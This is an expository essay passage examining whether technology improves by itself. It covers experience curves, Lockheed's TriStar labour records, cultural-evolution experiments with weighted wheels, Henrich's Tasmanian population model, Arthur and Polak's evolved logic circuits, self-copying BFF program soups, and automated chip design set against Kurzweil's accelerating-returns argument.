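Lafond and colleagues collected 152 records of labour productivity for ships, aircraft and vehicles, early and late costs for 523 military products, and price indices for ten branches of military procurement. They attribute the fall in costs about equally to experience and to a general trend over time. This is decent evidence that making more of something makes it cheaper, although the effect varied a lot between products. Their measure of experience also covers anything that grows with output, including research, so the study doesn't show that workers learned by doing the job.

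The difference between the two laws will soon matter in practice. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates, solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so the growth has to slow before then. The slowdown wouldn't affect costs under Moore's law, but under Wright's law solar power would cost $12 to $15 per megawatt-hour in 2050 instead of $8. They regard the choice between the laws as an open question.

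### How blind trial and error produces the same curve

Even where experience cuts costs, we can infer little from the shape of the curve about who or what gained the experience. Novikov (2026) notes in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* that researchers have found similar curves for telegraph operators, rats in mazes, aircraft factories and artificial neural networks, whose errors fall in a regular way as engineers give them more data.

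Novikov explains the similarity with a model in which a learner meets one situation after another and either has or hasn't mastered each one. A new worker on an aircraft assembly line sees the common faults in the first week, but a rare one may not turn up until the thousandth plane. If a few situations are common and a long tail are rare, progress follows a power law, the same type of curve as Wright's. If all are equally common, the curve is exponential. In this model, the curve's shape depends mainly on the job and less on the learner. Novikov also identifies three mechanisms that produce curves of indistinguishable shape.

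Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out generalisation, since mastering one situation doesn't help with any other. But Watson and colleagues use generalisation to distinguish learning from optimisation. If a learner that can't generalise still produces a normal learning curve, the curve can't be evidence of learning in that stronger sense.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, managed to produce the curve with no learner at all. In their model, a technology is a set of components, each with its own cost, and changing one component also changes the cost of others that depend on it. Replacing a forklift with a conveyor belt, for instance, might mean rearranging the packing tables. The model repeats four steps:

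1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the group of components whose costs depend on it, including the component itself.
3. Draw a new random cost for everything in the group.
4. Keep the new costs if the group's total has fallen, and otherwise go back to the old ones.

The simplest case is a single component, where each random try gives a cost between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. If the current cost is 0.5, half of all tries will beat it, and if it is 0.1, only a tenth will. Each success halves the cost on average, which makes the next success about half as likely. The average cost after t tries is 1/(1 + t), which is close to Wright's formula with b equal to 1.

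Links between components slow this down. If each change affects three components, all three new costs have to be fairly low at once. Halving the group's cost then makes the next success eight times less likely, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. In general, McNerney and colleagues find that b = 1/(γd). Here d is the number of components that each change affects, and γ measures how hard it is to find a cheaper version of any one of them. When γd is 1, cost halves with each doubling of the number of tries. When γd is 3, cost falls by about 20 per cent, which is Wright's figure.

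The long-run rate of improvement depends on how tightly the design links the components, not on how many there are. This gives some support to what Kelly says about modules. A designer who splits a machine into more independent parts, as Hora did with his watches, should see it improve faster. When some components have many more links than others, the components that are hardest to improve come to dominate the cost. The cost then stays flat for long periods and drops suddenly when one of them improves.

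This process works without any understanding of forklifts or packing tables, but it needs something to make changes, compare costs and keep the cheaper version. In a real factory, people do all of that. The model's guesses don't become better informed as it runs. People should do better, as McNerney and colleagues say, because an intelligent designer can draw on science and earlier designs.

So the process optimises without learning in the stronger sense, and it never gets better at finding improvements. They become steadily rarer. The model doesn't prove that real factories work this way, and it counts attempts at improvement, for which total production is only a rough substitute. But it does mean that even a smooth experience curve isn't evidence that a technology has learned how to improve itself.

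### Ships, airliners and the people who built them

Researchers have had to study individual shipyards and factories to find out who learned. The classic case is the Liberty ship, a standard cargo ship that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. The labour needed per ship fell quickly, and an influential 1965 study attributed this to workers and yards learning from experience.

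Thompson (2001), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, went back to the records in the National Archives and re-estimated the rate of learning with added data on investment in equipment. Lafond and colleagues, summarising this work, say that the earlier estimates were much too high and that most of the gain in labour productivity came from extra capital. A welder with a better crane can get more done without learning anything. Thompson also found that the yards achieved part of the gain by building lower-quality ships.

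Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, best shows where the know-how was kept. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, and gave Benkard its labour records for nearly all of them. Over the first 112 planes, the labour hours per plane fell by about 30 per cent with each doubling of output. The 112th took 226,000 hours, about one-sixth as many as the first. The hours then rose to a second peak at the 181st plane, which Lockheed finished in March 1980.

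Wright's formula can't explain a rise in costs, because total output never goes down. Benkard replaced total output with a stock of experience that grows with every plane but shrinks a little each month. In the version that fits best, 96 per cent of the stock remains after a month, so about 61 per cent remains after a year (0.96^12 ≈ 0.61) and half is gone in 17 months.

The likely reason is that the workers held the experience. Lockheed's output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, and it laid people off when orders fell. Later it often couldn't rehire them and had to train new ones. Its union contract made this worse, because senior workers had rights to other people's jobs, and filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work.

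A new version of the plane with a shorter fuselage, introduced in 1978, also raised the labour needed. Benkard estimates that only about 70 per cent of the experience carried over between the two versions, and that the first of the new planes took about 25 per cent more labour than another of the old type would have. He also tested whether a strike in 1977 explained the rising hours and found no important effect.

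Lockheed also made few changes to its production process once it was under way. Industry executives told Benkard that even changes meant to improve efficiency could set productivity back by disrupting workers' routines. So for most of the programme the workers became quicker while the factory stayed much the same. This was ordinary technological progress, but it was rather fragile because many of those workers then left.

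Some industries lose their experience more slowly. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, found that the wartime yards lost much less of it than earlier researchers had reported, and possibly none. Benkard suspects that forgetting is worst where products take a lot of labour and workers come and go quickly. In chemical plants and chip factories, by contrast, most of the learning comes from engineers fine-tuning the process, and the machine settings remain when workers leave.

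A plant can also gain knowledge from outside by buying new machines. Lafond and colleagues describe a 1993 study by Bahk and Gort, which found that the apparent improvement over calendar time disappeared or even reversed after accounting for how new each plant's equipment was. Much of what looked like learning by a whole industry may therefore have come from newer machinery. But engineers at other companies designed that machinery, and managers decided to buy it.

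## A wheel that improved without being understood

When Lockheed's workers left, much of its skill at building TriStars went with them. The opposite happens when a carpenter copies a smooth loom guide without hearing about the snapped threads, because the guide's design contains knowledge the carpenter lacks. Researchers who study human evolution disagree about how much of our technology depends on this kind of copying. Some mainly credit people's unusual ability to work out causes. Others think a good bow is too complicated for anyone to have worked out, and came from many small improvements that people kept without knowing why they helped. An experiment that Maxime Derex and colleagues published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019 tested whether a device can improve this way.

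The researchers used a wheel that rolled down a sloping track about a metre long. Each of its four spokes had a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, which makes 12^4, or 20,736, possible wheels. Weights close to the axle make the wheel easier to spin. Moving the top and right-hand weights outward gives it a better start but makes it harder to spin, so the fastest wheel is a compromise. They chose a wheel partly because earlier studies had found that Western students understand wheels poorly.

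The researchers arranged French university students into 14 chains of five. Each student had five tries at positioning the weights, choosing the positions on a computer while an experimenter moved the real weights. Everyone after the first student in a chain could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds, and part of each student's pay depended on how well the next one did. Afterwards the students took a ten-question test in which they looked at pairs of wheels and said which was faster, or that there was no difference.

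The first students' final wheels averaged 123.6 metres an hour, and the fifth students' averaged 145.7. The best possible speed was about 154, so four handovers closed more than 70 per cent of the gap. But the average score on the ten questions barely changed, from 4.6 for the first students to 4.5 for the fifth. Guessing would have scored about 3.3.

The last students had much better wheels than the first but apparently knew no more about them. The chain's improvements were in the positions of four weights, and a student who copied those positions got a fast wheel without knowing why it was fast. This supports the idea that a line of objects can hold knowledge that its makers lack, and it is better evidence than Kelly's beehive because the researchers measured what the individuals knew.

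The test also helps to separate learning from optimisation, because students had to answer questions about wheels they might never have built. Their scores did not rise along the chain, so the chain seems to have optimised one wheel without producing a general rule.

The improvement depended heavily on people, though. The students compared the speeds and decided what to try next, and without them the wheel would have stayed at its last setting. They didn't choose at random, whereas in the factory model every new cost is a random draw. Most of their wheels were either balanced or heavier towards the top right, which is a sensible place to look.

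Derex's team ran another 14 chains in which each student also passed on a short written theory of what made the wheel go faster. The theories made no clear difference to speed. Of the 56 students who inherited one, only six got a theory that covered both the spin and the start, and 18 got one that covered neither. Half-right theories narrowed the range of wheels students tried. Students who read that the weights should be near the axle built compact, balanced wheels, so they rarely saw what an unbalanced wheel could do. They did worse on questions about balance than students who had inherited no theory.

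### How much did the students understand?

François Osiurak, a psychologist in Lyon, thought the paper's experiment was cleverly designed, but its result contradicted his own view. He and his colleagues noticed that "no difference" was never the right answer on the test. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, Osiurak's account of what followed, explains that students may have lost marks by choosing that option because they assumed each of the three answers would be right about a third of the time. His team built a copy of the wheel, wrote a longer test without that option, and added a control group who never used the wheel. This time, understanding improved along with the wheel's speed.

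The criticism of the faulty option is fair, but the option probably isn't the whole explanation. Every student in a chain faced the same option, so it could have hidden a small rise in understanding more easily than a large one. A third version of the experiment also removed the option and got a different result from Osiurak's.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran 18 chains with 90 people in Gothenburg. The wheels again got faster. Scores on the ten-question test rose only slightly and were unrelated to wheel speed. But in this version everyone passed on a written theory, and these theories improved over the first four generations. Better theories were associated with faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the students did understand more and that the test was flawed, because it asked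 them to compare pairs of wheels when they had practised building them.

It is also possible that good sentences survived in a chain just as good wheels did, because each person could read the previous person's theory. Someone could repeat a good sentence without being able to apply it to a new pair of wheels, which would explain why the theories got better while the test scores hardly changed. It would also mean that the chain had stored something like a general rule, which is closer to learning in the stronger sense, though the rule would be useless without a reader.

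All three experiments found that the wheel improved, but their results differ on how well people understood it. Derex claimed that understanding isn't *necessary* for improvement, which could be true even if understanding usually helps. *The foundations of the human cultural niche* (Derex and Boyd, 2015) had already reported that it does help. In a computer game with human players and simple learning programs, human reasoning played an important part in producing innovations, though groups still made more complex things than anyone could make alone in the same time.

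More recent work suggests when people can do without understanding. In *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning*, chains of people played a fishing game and left messages for their successors. When conditions stayed the same, most messages said which bait to use. When conditions changed between generations, people tended to pass on which fish to aim for, and this helped their successors adapt. So a recipe may be enough until the world changes, when it can fail as the ground-nesting birds' habits did in the flood.

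Improvement without understanding also needs clear feedback. A student with a slow wheel found out in half a minute. *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions* points out that improvement is slower when results are noisy or delayed, and that people may keep a poor solution because it feels right. A builder who uses the wrong timber for a roof may not find out for 20 years, and by then apprentices will have copied the choice.

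### When there are too few people to learn from

The students in Lille always had someone to take over from them, and a screen passed on their settings exactly. Most crafts have neither a guaranteed successor nor an exact record. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models what happens when people copy a skill from one another imperfectly.

In the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies fall short, typically by an amount α, but they also vary, and β measures how much. A few learners do better than the person they copied, through luck or experiment. The more learners there are, the better the best of them is likely to be, and the next generation copies that one. If N is the number of learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

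−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Skill therefore grows only if the number of learners, N, is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). That is about 230 learners for a fairly simple skill with α/β = 6, and about 1,670 for a harder one with α/β = 8. If the number of learners fell from 4,000 to 1,000, people would keep getting better at the simple skill but slowly lose the hard one. This could happen without anyone becoming less clever, since Henrich assumes that all human groups have the same mental abilities. Progress in the model doesn't require much understanding either, because he attributes most of it to "lucky errors and occasional experiments".

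Henrich built the model to explain why Tasmanians lost tools. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, there were about 4,000 Tasmanians with a toolkit of about 24 items, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, stone tools outnumbered bone tools by three to one about 7,000 years ago. The ratio was 15 to one 3,000 years later, and then the bone tools disappeared. Stone tools became slightly finer over the same period, which fits the model if stone tools were easier to learn to make.

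Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up technologies they no longer needed in their climate. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived further south in similar weather, kept a much larger toolkit, including bone-tipped arrows that each took 14 steps and seven tools to make. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had contact with people on the mainland. Henrich also mentions the Torres Islands in the Pacific, whose inhabitants seem to have lost the ability to build seagoing canoes and were left with flimsy bamboo catamarans. It is hard to see why islanders would have chosen to give up seagoing canoes.

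### Objections to the Tasmanian story

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects both the model and Henrich's reading of the evidence. It says that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that population size stops mattering in simulations where people copy only a parent.

Henrich had partly anticipated this. He calculated that if people sometimes copy the best person and otherwise copy a parent, change slows down but the threshold stays the same. But his formula assumes that children lose no skill on average when they copy a parent. If they do lose some, a population needs more learners to keep the skill. How many more depends on how often people seek out the best person to copy, which seems to vary. Vaesen and colleagues cite a study that found that Fijians do this for fishing and growing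 yams, and others that found different habits elsewhere.

Their objection about Tasmania is more damaging. They say that bone points are the only tools the Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. The Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes, which were all harder to make. If that is right, they lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, the opposite of what Henrich's model predicts. Henrich has a longer list of probable losses, including warm clothing, but he doesn't claim to know in every case whether the Tasmanians lost a technology or never had it. He also calls the canoes crude. The fish bones that vanish from the record about 3,800 years ago are disputed as evidence that the Tasmanians once ate fish, because they may have come from the stomachs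 of seals.

One island is too little evidence, so researchers have compared many societies. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), by Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, compares the fishing equipment of ten Pacific island groups around the time of early European contact and reports that islands with fewer people had simpler equipment. According to the science writer Matt Ridley, they scored each tool by its working parts, so a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one and a baited crab trap as 16. Two earlier studies had found no link between population and complexity, but Kline and Boyd say those used continental groups whose contact with their neighbours was unknown. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (2013), by Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, found the same pattern as Kline and Boyd in 40 farming and herding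 groups.

Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, and only these two supported population size as a cause. Four of the others found that toolkits varied only with environmental risk, such as the danger of running out of food. Neither of the two favourable studies allowed for specialisation. A large society can support a full-time canoe builder, whose extra practice could produce better canoes even if the number of learners made no difference.

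In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2016) accused the critics of misunderstanding the work and ignoring much of the evidence. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) answered in *Reply to Henrich et al* that they had denied only that population size explained the archaeological record, not that it could matter.

Experiments haven't resolved whether larger populations help technology improve. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier makers, and the planes improved over the generations only when people saw the work of one maker. Seeing more planes may have overloaded their memories. In Derex and Boyd's game, by contrast, large and partly connected groups did best. We can learn little about a population of thousands from an experiment with a choice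 of four planes.

The effect of population size is therefore plausible but inconsistent. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* notes that it may be stronger among food producers than among hunter-gatherers, which would weaken Henrich's argument about the Tasmanians, who were hunter-gatherers.

But the dispute matters more for archaeology than for the claim that technology learns. If Henrich is right, bone tools disappeared because too few people were available to keep up the skill. If his critics are right, people who could make harder things stopped making bone points for some other reason, perhaps by choice. On both accounts, the craft lasted only as long as people kept learning it and thought it worth the trouble. The old bone tools still in the ground at Rocky Cape could have served as patterns only if someone had dug them up and copied them.

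## Computer models in which technologies build or copy themselves

Researchers can build computer models in which artefacts copy themselves and combine to make new ones, neither of which a real bone tool can do. They can then leave the model running to see how far the artefacts develop without people.

One of these worlds grew out of a theory of invention by W. Brian Arthur, the economist whose circuit model Kelly cites. Arthur thinks Darwin's mechanism explains only part of technological change. In *Where Darwin doesn't fit*, he points out that helicopters and mobile phones improve as people vary them and keep the better designs, but nobody gets a jet engine by accumulating small changes to a piston engine. Radically new technologies come from combining old ones. In 1912, for example, engineers combined a triode vacuum tube with other circuit parts to make an amplifier. The amplifier made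 possible the oscillator, which produces pure waves, and further combinations led to radio transmitters and receivers. In *Does Technology Evolve?*, Arthur (2009) adds that people occasionally create new parts by using existing technology to capture a newly discovered natural phenomenon.

Ellul also thought that technique grew by "automatic" combination. In *The Evolution of Technology within a Simple Computer Model*, Arthur and Polak (2004) make a claim nearly as strong, that technology creates itself from itself, provided we "bracket the human activities that create new technologies". That condition excludes a large part of the process.

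### What patents show about combination

The United States Patent Office labels each patent with codes for the technologies that make it new, from a list of about 161,000. In *Invention as a combinatorial process* (2015), Youn, Strumsky and colleagues used these codes to study patents granted between 1790 and 2010, and found that 77 per cent had at least two. In the nineteenth century nearly half of patents had only one code, but the share has since fallen to about 12 per cent. Throughout the period, roughly 60 per cent of new patents had a combination of codes that no earlier patent had used. New codes became much rarer after about 1870. Judging by these figures, inventors now mostly combine existing technologies in new ways.

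The slowdown after 1870 may be partly an illusion, because examiners who introduce a code also apply it to older patents. A technology that they first recognised in 1990 can therefore appear to date from 1880. Lafond and Kim (2017), in *Long-run dynamics of the U.S. patent classification system*, counted the main classes that the patent office was using at each date and found that the number grew steadily by about two and a half a year. When the same patents are sorted by today's classes, most classes seem to date from the nineteenth century. Lafond and Kim studied broad classes rather than the finer codes, so they don't overturn the finding of a slowdown, but the history of the codes is probably distorted in a similar way.

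The evidence that inventors combine things is stronger, but we can learn little from it about whether technology could combine things on its own. The 161,000 codes make about 13 billion possible pairs, and the patent office has granted only about 10 million patents, so inventors can have patented only a tiny fraction of the pairs. They presumably had reasons for trying the ones they did. Arthur and his colleague Wolfgang Polak had to build a computer model without inventors to find out what happens in their absence.

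### Growing an adder from one part

The technologies in their world are logic circuits, which turn one set of 1s and 0s into another. At the start there is usually only one, the NAND gate, which outputs 0 if both its inputs are 1 and outputs 1 otherwise. There is also a list of needs, meaning jobs for circuits to do, such as comparing two numbers or adding them. The program then repeats this routine:

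1. Choose up to 12 of the available circuits and wire them together at random.
2. Compare the behaviour of the result with every need on the list.
3. Keep the new circuit if it comes closer to meeting some need than any existing circuit does, or if it does the same job more cheaply.
4. Seal it up as a single part for use in later circuits, and put it in place of whatever it has beaten.

At the third step, the program can keep a circuit that only partly meets a need. In one run, a circuit called TECH-712 got two of the three digits right when adding a pair of two-digit binary numbers. The program kept it and later added parts that corrected the remaining digit.

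Arthur reports in *An Experiment in Evolution* that a run of 250,000 steps took about 20 hours, with no human intervention once it had started. By then the program had built circuits that could compare two 4-bit numbers (binary numbers with four digits) and others that could add them, though not every run produced all of these. The most impressive product was an 8-bit adder, the basis of a simple calculator. It took only 64,000 steps, but Arthur and Polak had first cut the list of needs to those they thought would help to build adders. With the full list, some runs needed more than 675,000 steps to produce even a 4-bit adder.

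An 8-bit adder has 16 inputs, eight for each number, and nine outputs. The inputs can form 2^16, or 65,536, different patterns. For each pattern, each of the nine outputs can be 0 or 1, so it takes 9 × 65,536 = 589,824 binary choices to specify what a circuit with these inputs and outputs does. That makes 2^589,824, or about 10^177,554, possible functions, and only one of them is addition.

Arthur and Polak conclude that random search had a negligible chance of finding the 8-bit adder in 250,000 steps. They are right, although the number of possible functions makes the odds look worse than they are. Nearly all of those functions would require huge circuits, whereas an 8-bit adder can be built from 72 NAND gates. There are fewer than 10^300 ways to wire 72 gates together, which is still far too many for a blind search.

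The program succeeded because it could build complex circuits gradually from simpler ones. An important simpler circuit is the full adder, which adds two digits and a carry. When Arthur and Polak deleted the full adder from the shortened list of needs, the program failed to find even a 2-bit adder in a million steps. It could still build a full adder, but it no longer had an instruction to keep one.

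Arthur suggests that, in the same way, radar might not have developed without radio and a need for radio communication. *The mathematical structure of innovation* (2019) gives this idea some support. It looks for combinations of parts that make further technologies easier to build, just as treating "ad" as a single unit makes some longer words easier to assemble. In the three domains it covers, almost all such combinations were already complete technologies.

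In Arthur and Polak's circuit model, a good part can make the next discovery easier, whereas in the factory model of McNerney and colleagues, each improvement makes the next one harder to find. For instance, a full adder might appear after 32,000 steps, and adders for two, three and four digits would follow fairly quickly. The stock of parts now contained something general about arithmetic, which helped with needs that no circuit had yet met. This is close to learning in the stronger sense that Watson's group uses, and it happened without an engineer inside the program.

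The program had the limits that Watson's group would expect. When Arthur and Polak replaced the orderly needs with random ones, which had no pattern in common with the simpler circuits, it often failed to meet them. The search method also never improved. The parts got better, but the program was still wiring them together at random on the last step.

### Who wrote the list?

In The Technium, Kelly writes that stable patterns of machines emerge repeatedly in Arthur's model, and that adding or removing a few pieces doesn't change the results. He calls the patterns "autonomously self-generated".

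Kelly is partly right. Arthur and Polak got similarly complicated circuits when they started from a different gate, and the same simple circuits appeared in run after run. But the order in which they appeared varied, and each run left some of the complex needs unmet, not always the same ones. Removing a single need was enough to stop the adders from developing. Kelly also misreads the huge number as the odds against 16 logic units of nine varieties coming together correctly. The 16 and the 9 are the numbers of inputs and outputs in the adder.

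His more serious omission is the list of needs, which Arthur and Polak wrote. The program tried out circuits on its own, but it used their list to select which ones to keep. For the 8-bit adder, they also chose the stepping stones, and they already knew how adders work, so some of the knowledge that seemed to emerge from the program was in the list from the beginning.

Arthur and Polak would have liked the needs to come from agents living in the artificial world, but left this out to avoid complicating the model. They also acknowledge that real inventors rarely combine parts at random and that real needs don't come in a posted list. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2025) addresses part of this problem with a model in which a society's technologies interact with its needs, problems and goals. This is more realistic than a fixed list,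 but the needs are still those of a society of people.

In *An -ology of technology*, his 2010 review of Arthur's book *The Nature of Technology* for *Issues in Science and Technology*, Dan Gordon was not much impressed by the experiment. He called it "proof by simulation" and compared it to Stanley Miller's 1950s experiment, in which sparks passed through simple chemicals produced amino acids but not much else. Gordon guessed that the program never got far beyond 8-bit adders. The published list of needs stops at 8-bit adders, so the program had no instruction to look for bigger ones. This partly defends the experiment, but it also means that Arthur and Polak chose where progress would end.

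### Programs that copy themselves

In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google left out the list altogether. Their experiment begins with a "soup" of random 64-byte programs in a very simple language called BFF. Only a few of the bytes are commands, and the rest mean nothing. The computer picks two programs at random, joins them end to end, runs the result as one program, then cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup. A program can overwrite itself or its partner while it runs. The experiment does not score or reward the programs.

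The soup stays disordered for a long time, until a program appears that happens to copy itself over whatever it is joined to. Its copies do the same, and soon its descendants make up much of the soup. In 40 per cent of runs, this takeover happened within 16,000 epochs, or rounds of pairing. Self-copying programs arose even when the team switched off random mutation, so that the programs changed only by running.

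These programs still undergo a kind of selection, but nobody has to choose which ones succeed. A program becomes common by copying itself, which is much closer to natural selection than anything in Arthur and Polak's model.

Agüera y Arcas drew a bold conclusion about how this happens. In a talk, Agüera y Arcas (2025), in *Computing, Life, and Intelligence*, argued that such digital life evolves mainly by small copying entities merging into bigger ones, and not by the random mutation and selection of the usual Darwinian account. A year later, he and four colleagues published results that undercut this. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, had built a detector that could recognise a self-copying program as soon as it appeared, before it spread. They could therefore compare the soup with methods in which programs never meet at all:

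| How the programs arise | Average number tested before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Programs run in pairs, as in the original soup | 5 million |
| Fresh random programs, all byte values equally likely | 29 million |
| Fresh random programs, half of the bytes commands | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the commands | 94,000 |
| Gradual mutation of 1 byte in 100, all values equally likely | 440 million |
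| Gradual mutation of 1 byte in 100, with commands and 64 favoured | 990,000 |

The value 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so it can set the reading and writing positions exactly one program apart. Knierim and colleagues conclude that running programs in pairs is not an unusually powerful way to find self-copiers. The table supports this conclusion with the reservation that random change is faster only when researchers make some byte values more likely than others. When all byte values are equally likely, the soup finds self-copiers about six times as fast as fresh random programs and nearly 90 times as fast as gradual mutation.

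They also tested merging directly, by cancelling any interaction that produced too complex a combination of copied pieces. Self-copying programs still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the tightest limits, but they no longer took over the soup. Merging therefore doesn't seem necessary for copying to begin, although programs have to interact for it to spread.

Whether self-copying programs arise also depends on the programming language. *Computational Life* includes a minimal language in which such programs are possible but none had arisen. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) compares the soup to Nils Barricelli's much earlier "numerical organisms", which also came to copy themselves through simple local rules. It notes that the BFF soup has a fixed interpreter, the software that reads each byte and carries out the command. The programs can rewrite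 one another but not the interpreter, which people wrote.

### Copying and usefulness together

The self-copying programs only make more of themselves and do no useful work, such as adding numbers or controlling an engine. Arthur and Polak's circuits do useful jobs, but none of them can make another circuit, and the surrounding program has to store and reuse them.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, combined self-replication with computing tasks. Their soup contained 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, divided into 32 groups. Each group had its own polynomial to compute, such as a quadratic or cubic. A program that got the right answers could always interact with another, apart from a penalty for slowness, while one that failed had a 30 per cent chance of doing so. Even a program that answered correctly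 had to contain the code to copy itself in order to be copied.

Programs that could both copy themselves and solve tasks emerged from the random bytes. The first successful copiers used all 32 of their bytes for copying, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Then a type took over that needed only a few bytes for copying and had room left for arithmetic. The pressure to solve tasks made this change happen sooner.

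Solutions to easy tasks helped with harder ones here too. When the whole population worked on one task at a time, it solved at most the 15 simplest of the 32 tasks, and giving credit for nearly right answers didn't help. It did far better when the groups worked on different tasks and 5 per cent of pairings drew a partner from the whole population, which let code from an easy task reach a group working on a harder one.

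Cicala and colleagues then traced the routes by which programs had reached the harder tasks, and trained a new population on one common route. On quadratics and cubics, this worked markedly better than simply going from easy to hard. This goes a step beyond Arthur and Polak, who had to pick a good set of stepping stones for the 8-bit adder themselves. Cicala and colleagues still wrote all 32 tasks, but the order came from the routes the earlier programs had taken.

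However, having to copy themselves made the programs worse at the tasks. When the researchers had the computer do the copying, the programs solved more of the harder tasks because they could use all their bytes for arithmetic. A designer who only wants useful results therefore has little reason to make a technology reproduce itself. Kelly expects machines to take over making machines, but this experiment suggests that they could do a lot of useful work without ever gaining that ability.

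All these models also leave out most of what makes real technology difficult. Any two circuits will connect, and any two programs will run together. Arthur chose circuits partly because it would be hard to compute whether combining papermaking with the Haber process, which makes ammonia, would do anything useful. The computer can also test each variant immediately, using almost no resources, whereas faults in a new drug or a roof timber may take years to appear. None of the models includes the mines and factories needed to supply the parts.

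Unlike Butler's steam engine, each of the self-copying programs contains the instructions for making another, as a clover seed does. But a BFF program copies only its 64 bytes. A clover seed also grows the cells that read its instructions, so to reproduce in the same way, the program would have to make another computer as well.

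## Computer chips that help design computer chips

Kevin Kelly and John Smart think computers have already begun to help make other computers. According to Kelly, by 2008 chips were helping to design most of the world's new chips. In his 2003 talk at Stanford, Smart contrasted Intel's circuits of the 1970s, which had about a thousand transistors, with a product of the 1990s that, according to Chou's notes, "humans didn't design" because design software had done it.

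A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a chip is a piece of silicon with many of them. Engineers drew the first chips by hand. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, few enough for a small team to draw and check. A large processor now has more than 100 billion. One person who drew a transistor every second, without sleeping, would need about 3,200 years to finish. A thousand people could do it in just over three years, but they would also have to connect the transistors, check that every signal arrived on time, and redo much of the work whenever someone changed the design.

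Since the 1980s, software has taken over most of this work, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Engineers describe what the circuit should do in a language that looks like computer code.
2. A synthesis program turns the description into logic gates, using a library of ready-made ones.
3. A placement and routing program decides where each gate goes and how the wires run.
4. Other programs check that the layout matches the description, runs fast enough and obeys the factory's rules.

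In the second and third steps, the software tries a huge number of arrangements and keeps the ones that score best on speed, power use and area. It also contains much of what the layout engineers of the 1970s knew, in a form that a machine can use without anyone reading it. The village carpenter's loom guide had nothing like that. But engineers wrote the software, and other engineers still write the description and set the targets, just as Arthur and Polak wrote the list of needs for their adders.

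People also do a great deal of work around the software. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) estimates that a leading-edge chip costs well over $400 million and takes a team of hundreds 18 to 36 months. More than half of the money often goes on looking for bugs. So Kelly was right that chips help to design chips, but Smart's claim that humans didn't design them goes too far.

### Moore's law and accelerating returns

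Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, first noticed the pattern in 1965, when the doubling took about a year.

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil treats Moore's law as one case of a "law of accelerating returns", which he proposed in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. According to this law, evolving systems, including technology, change at an exponentially increasing rate. When one technology reaches its limits, people invent another that continues the trend, as transistors did after vacuum tubes. Kurzweil calculated that the 21st century would see about as much progress as 20,000 years at the rate of the century's first years, and that machine intelligence would surpass human intelligence within a few decades.

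His mathematical argument is a version of the idea that chips help to design chips. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = aW and dW/dt = bV

Together these give dV/dt = abV, so computing power grows exponentially, at the constant proportional rate ab. Kurzweil then adds N, the amount that people spend on computing. Knowledge now grows by bNV per unit of time, and computing power grows at the proportional rate abN, which increases as spending rises.

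The equations have no separate term for researchers. Knowledge simply accumulates as computers get more powerful, which is the point at issue.

### Eighteen times the research for the same growth

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that keeping Moore's law going by doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

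The calculation, which Bloom and colleagues set out in full in a 2017 working paper, starts from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" treats the growth in transistors per chip as constant since 1971, at about 35 per cent a year, compounded continuously, which means doubling every two years. It estimates the number of researchers by adding up research spending at 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip-making equipment, then dividing the total by the average pay of male graduates. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. If growth stayed the same over that period, each researcher must have produced an eighteenth as much of it. Research productivity therefore fell by 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years.

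If productivity had held steady, 18 times the research would have raised the growth rate from 35 per cent a year to 630 per cent. Kurzweil's equations predict a similar acceleration when spending on computing rises. He uses different measures, calculations per dollar and all spending on computing, so this isn't an exact test of his equations. But the lack of such an acceleration is evidence against the idea that better chips automatically speed up the search for better chips.

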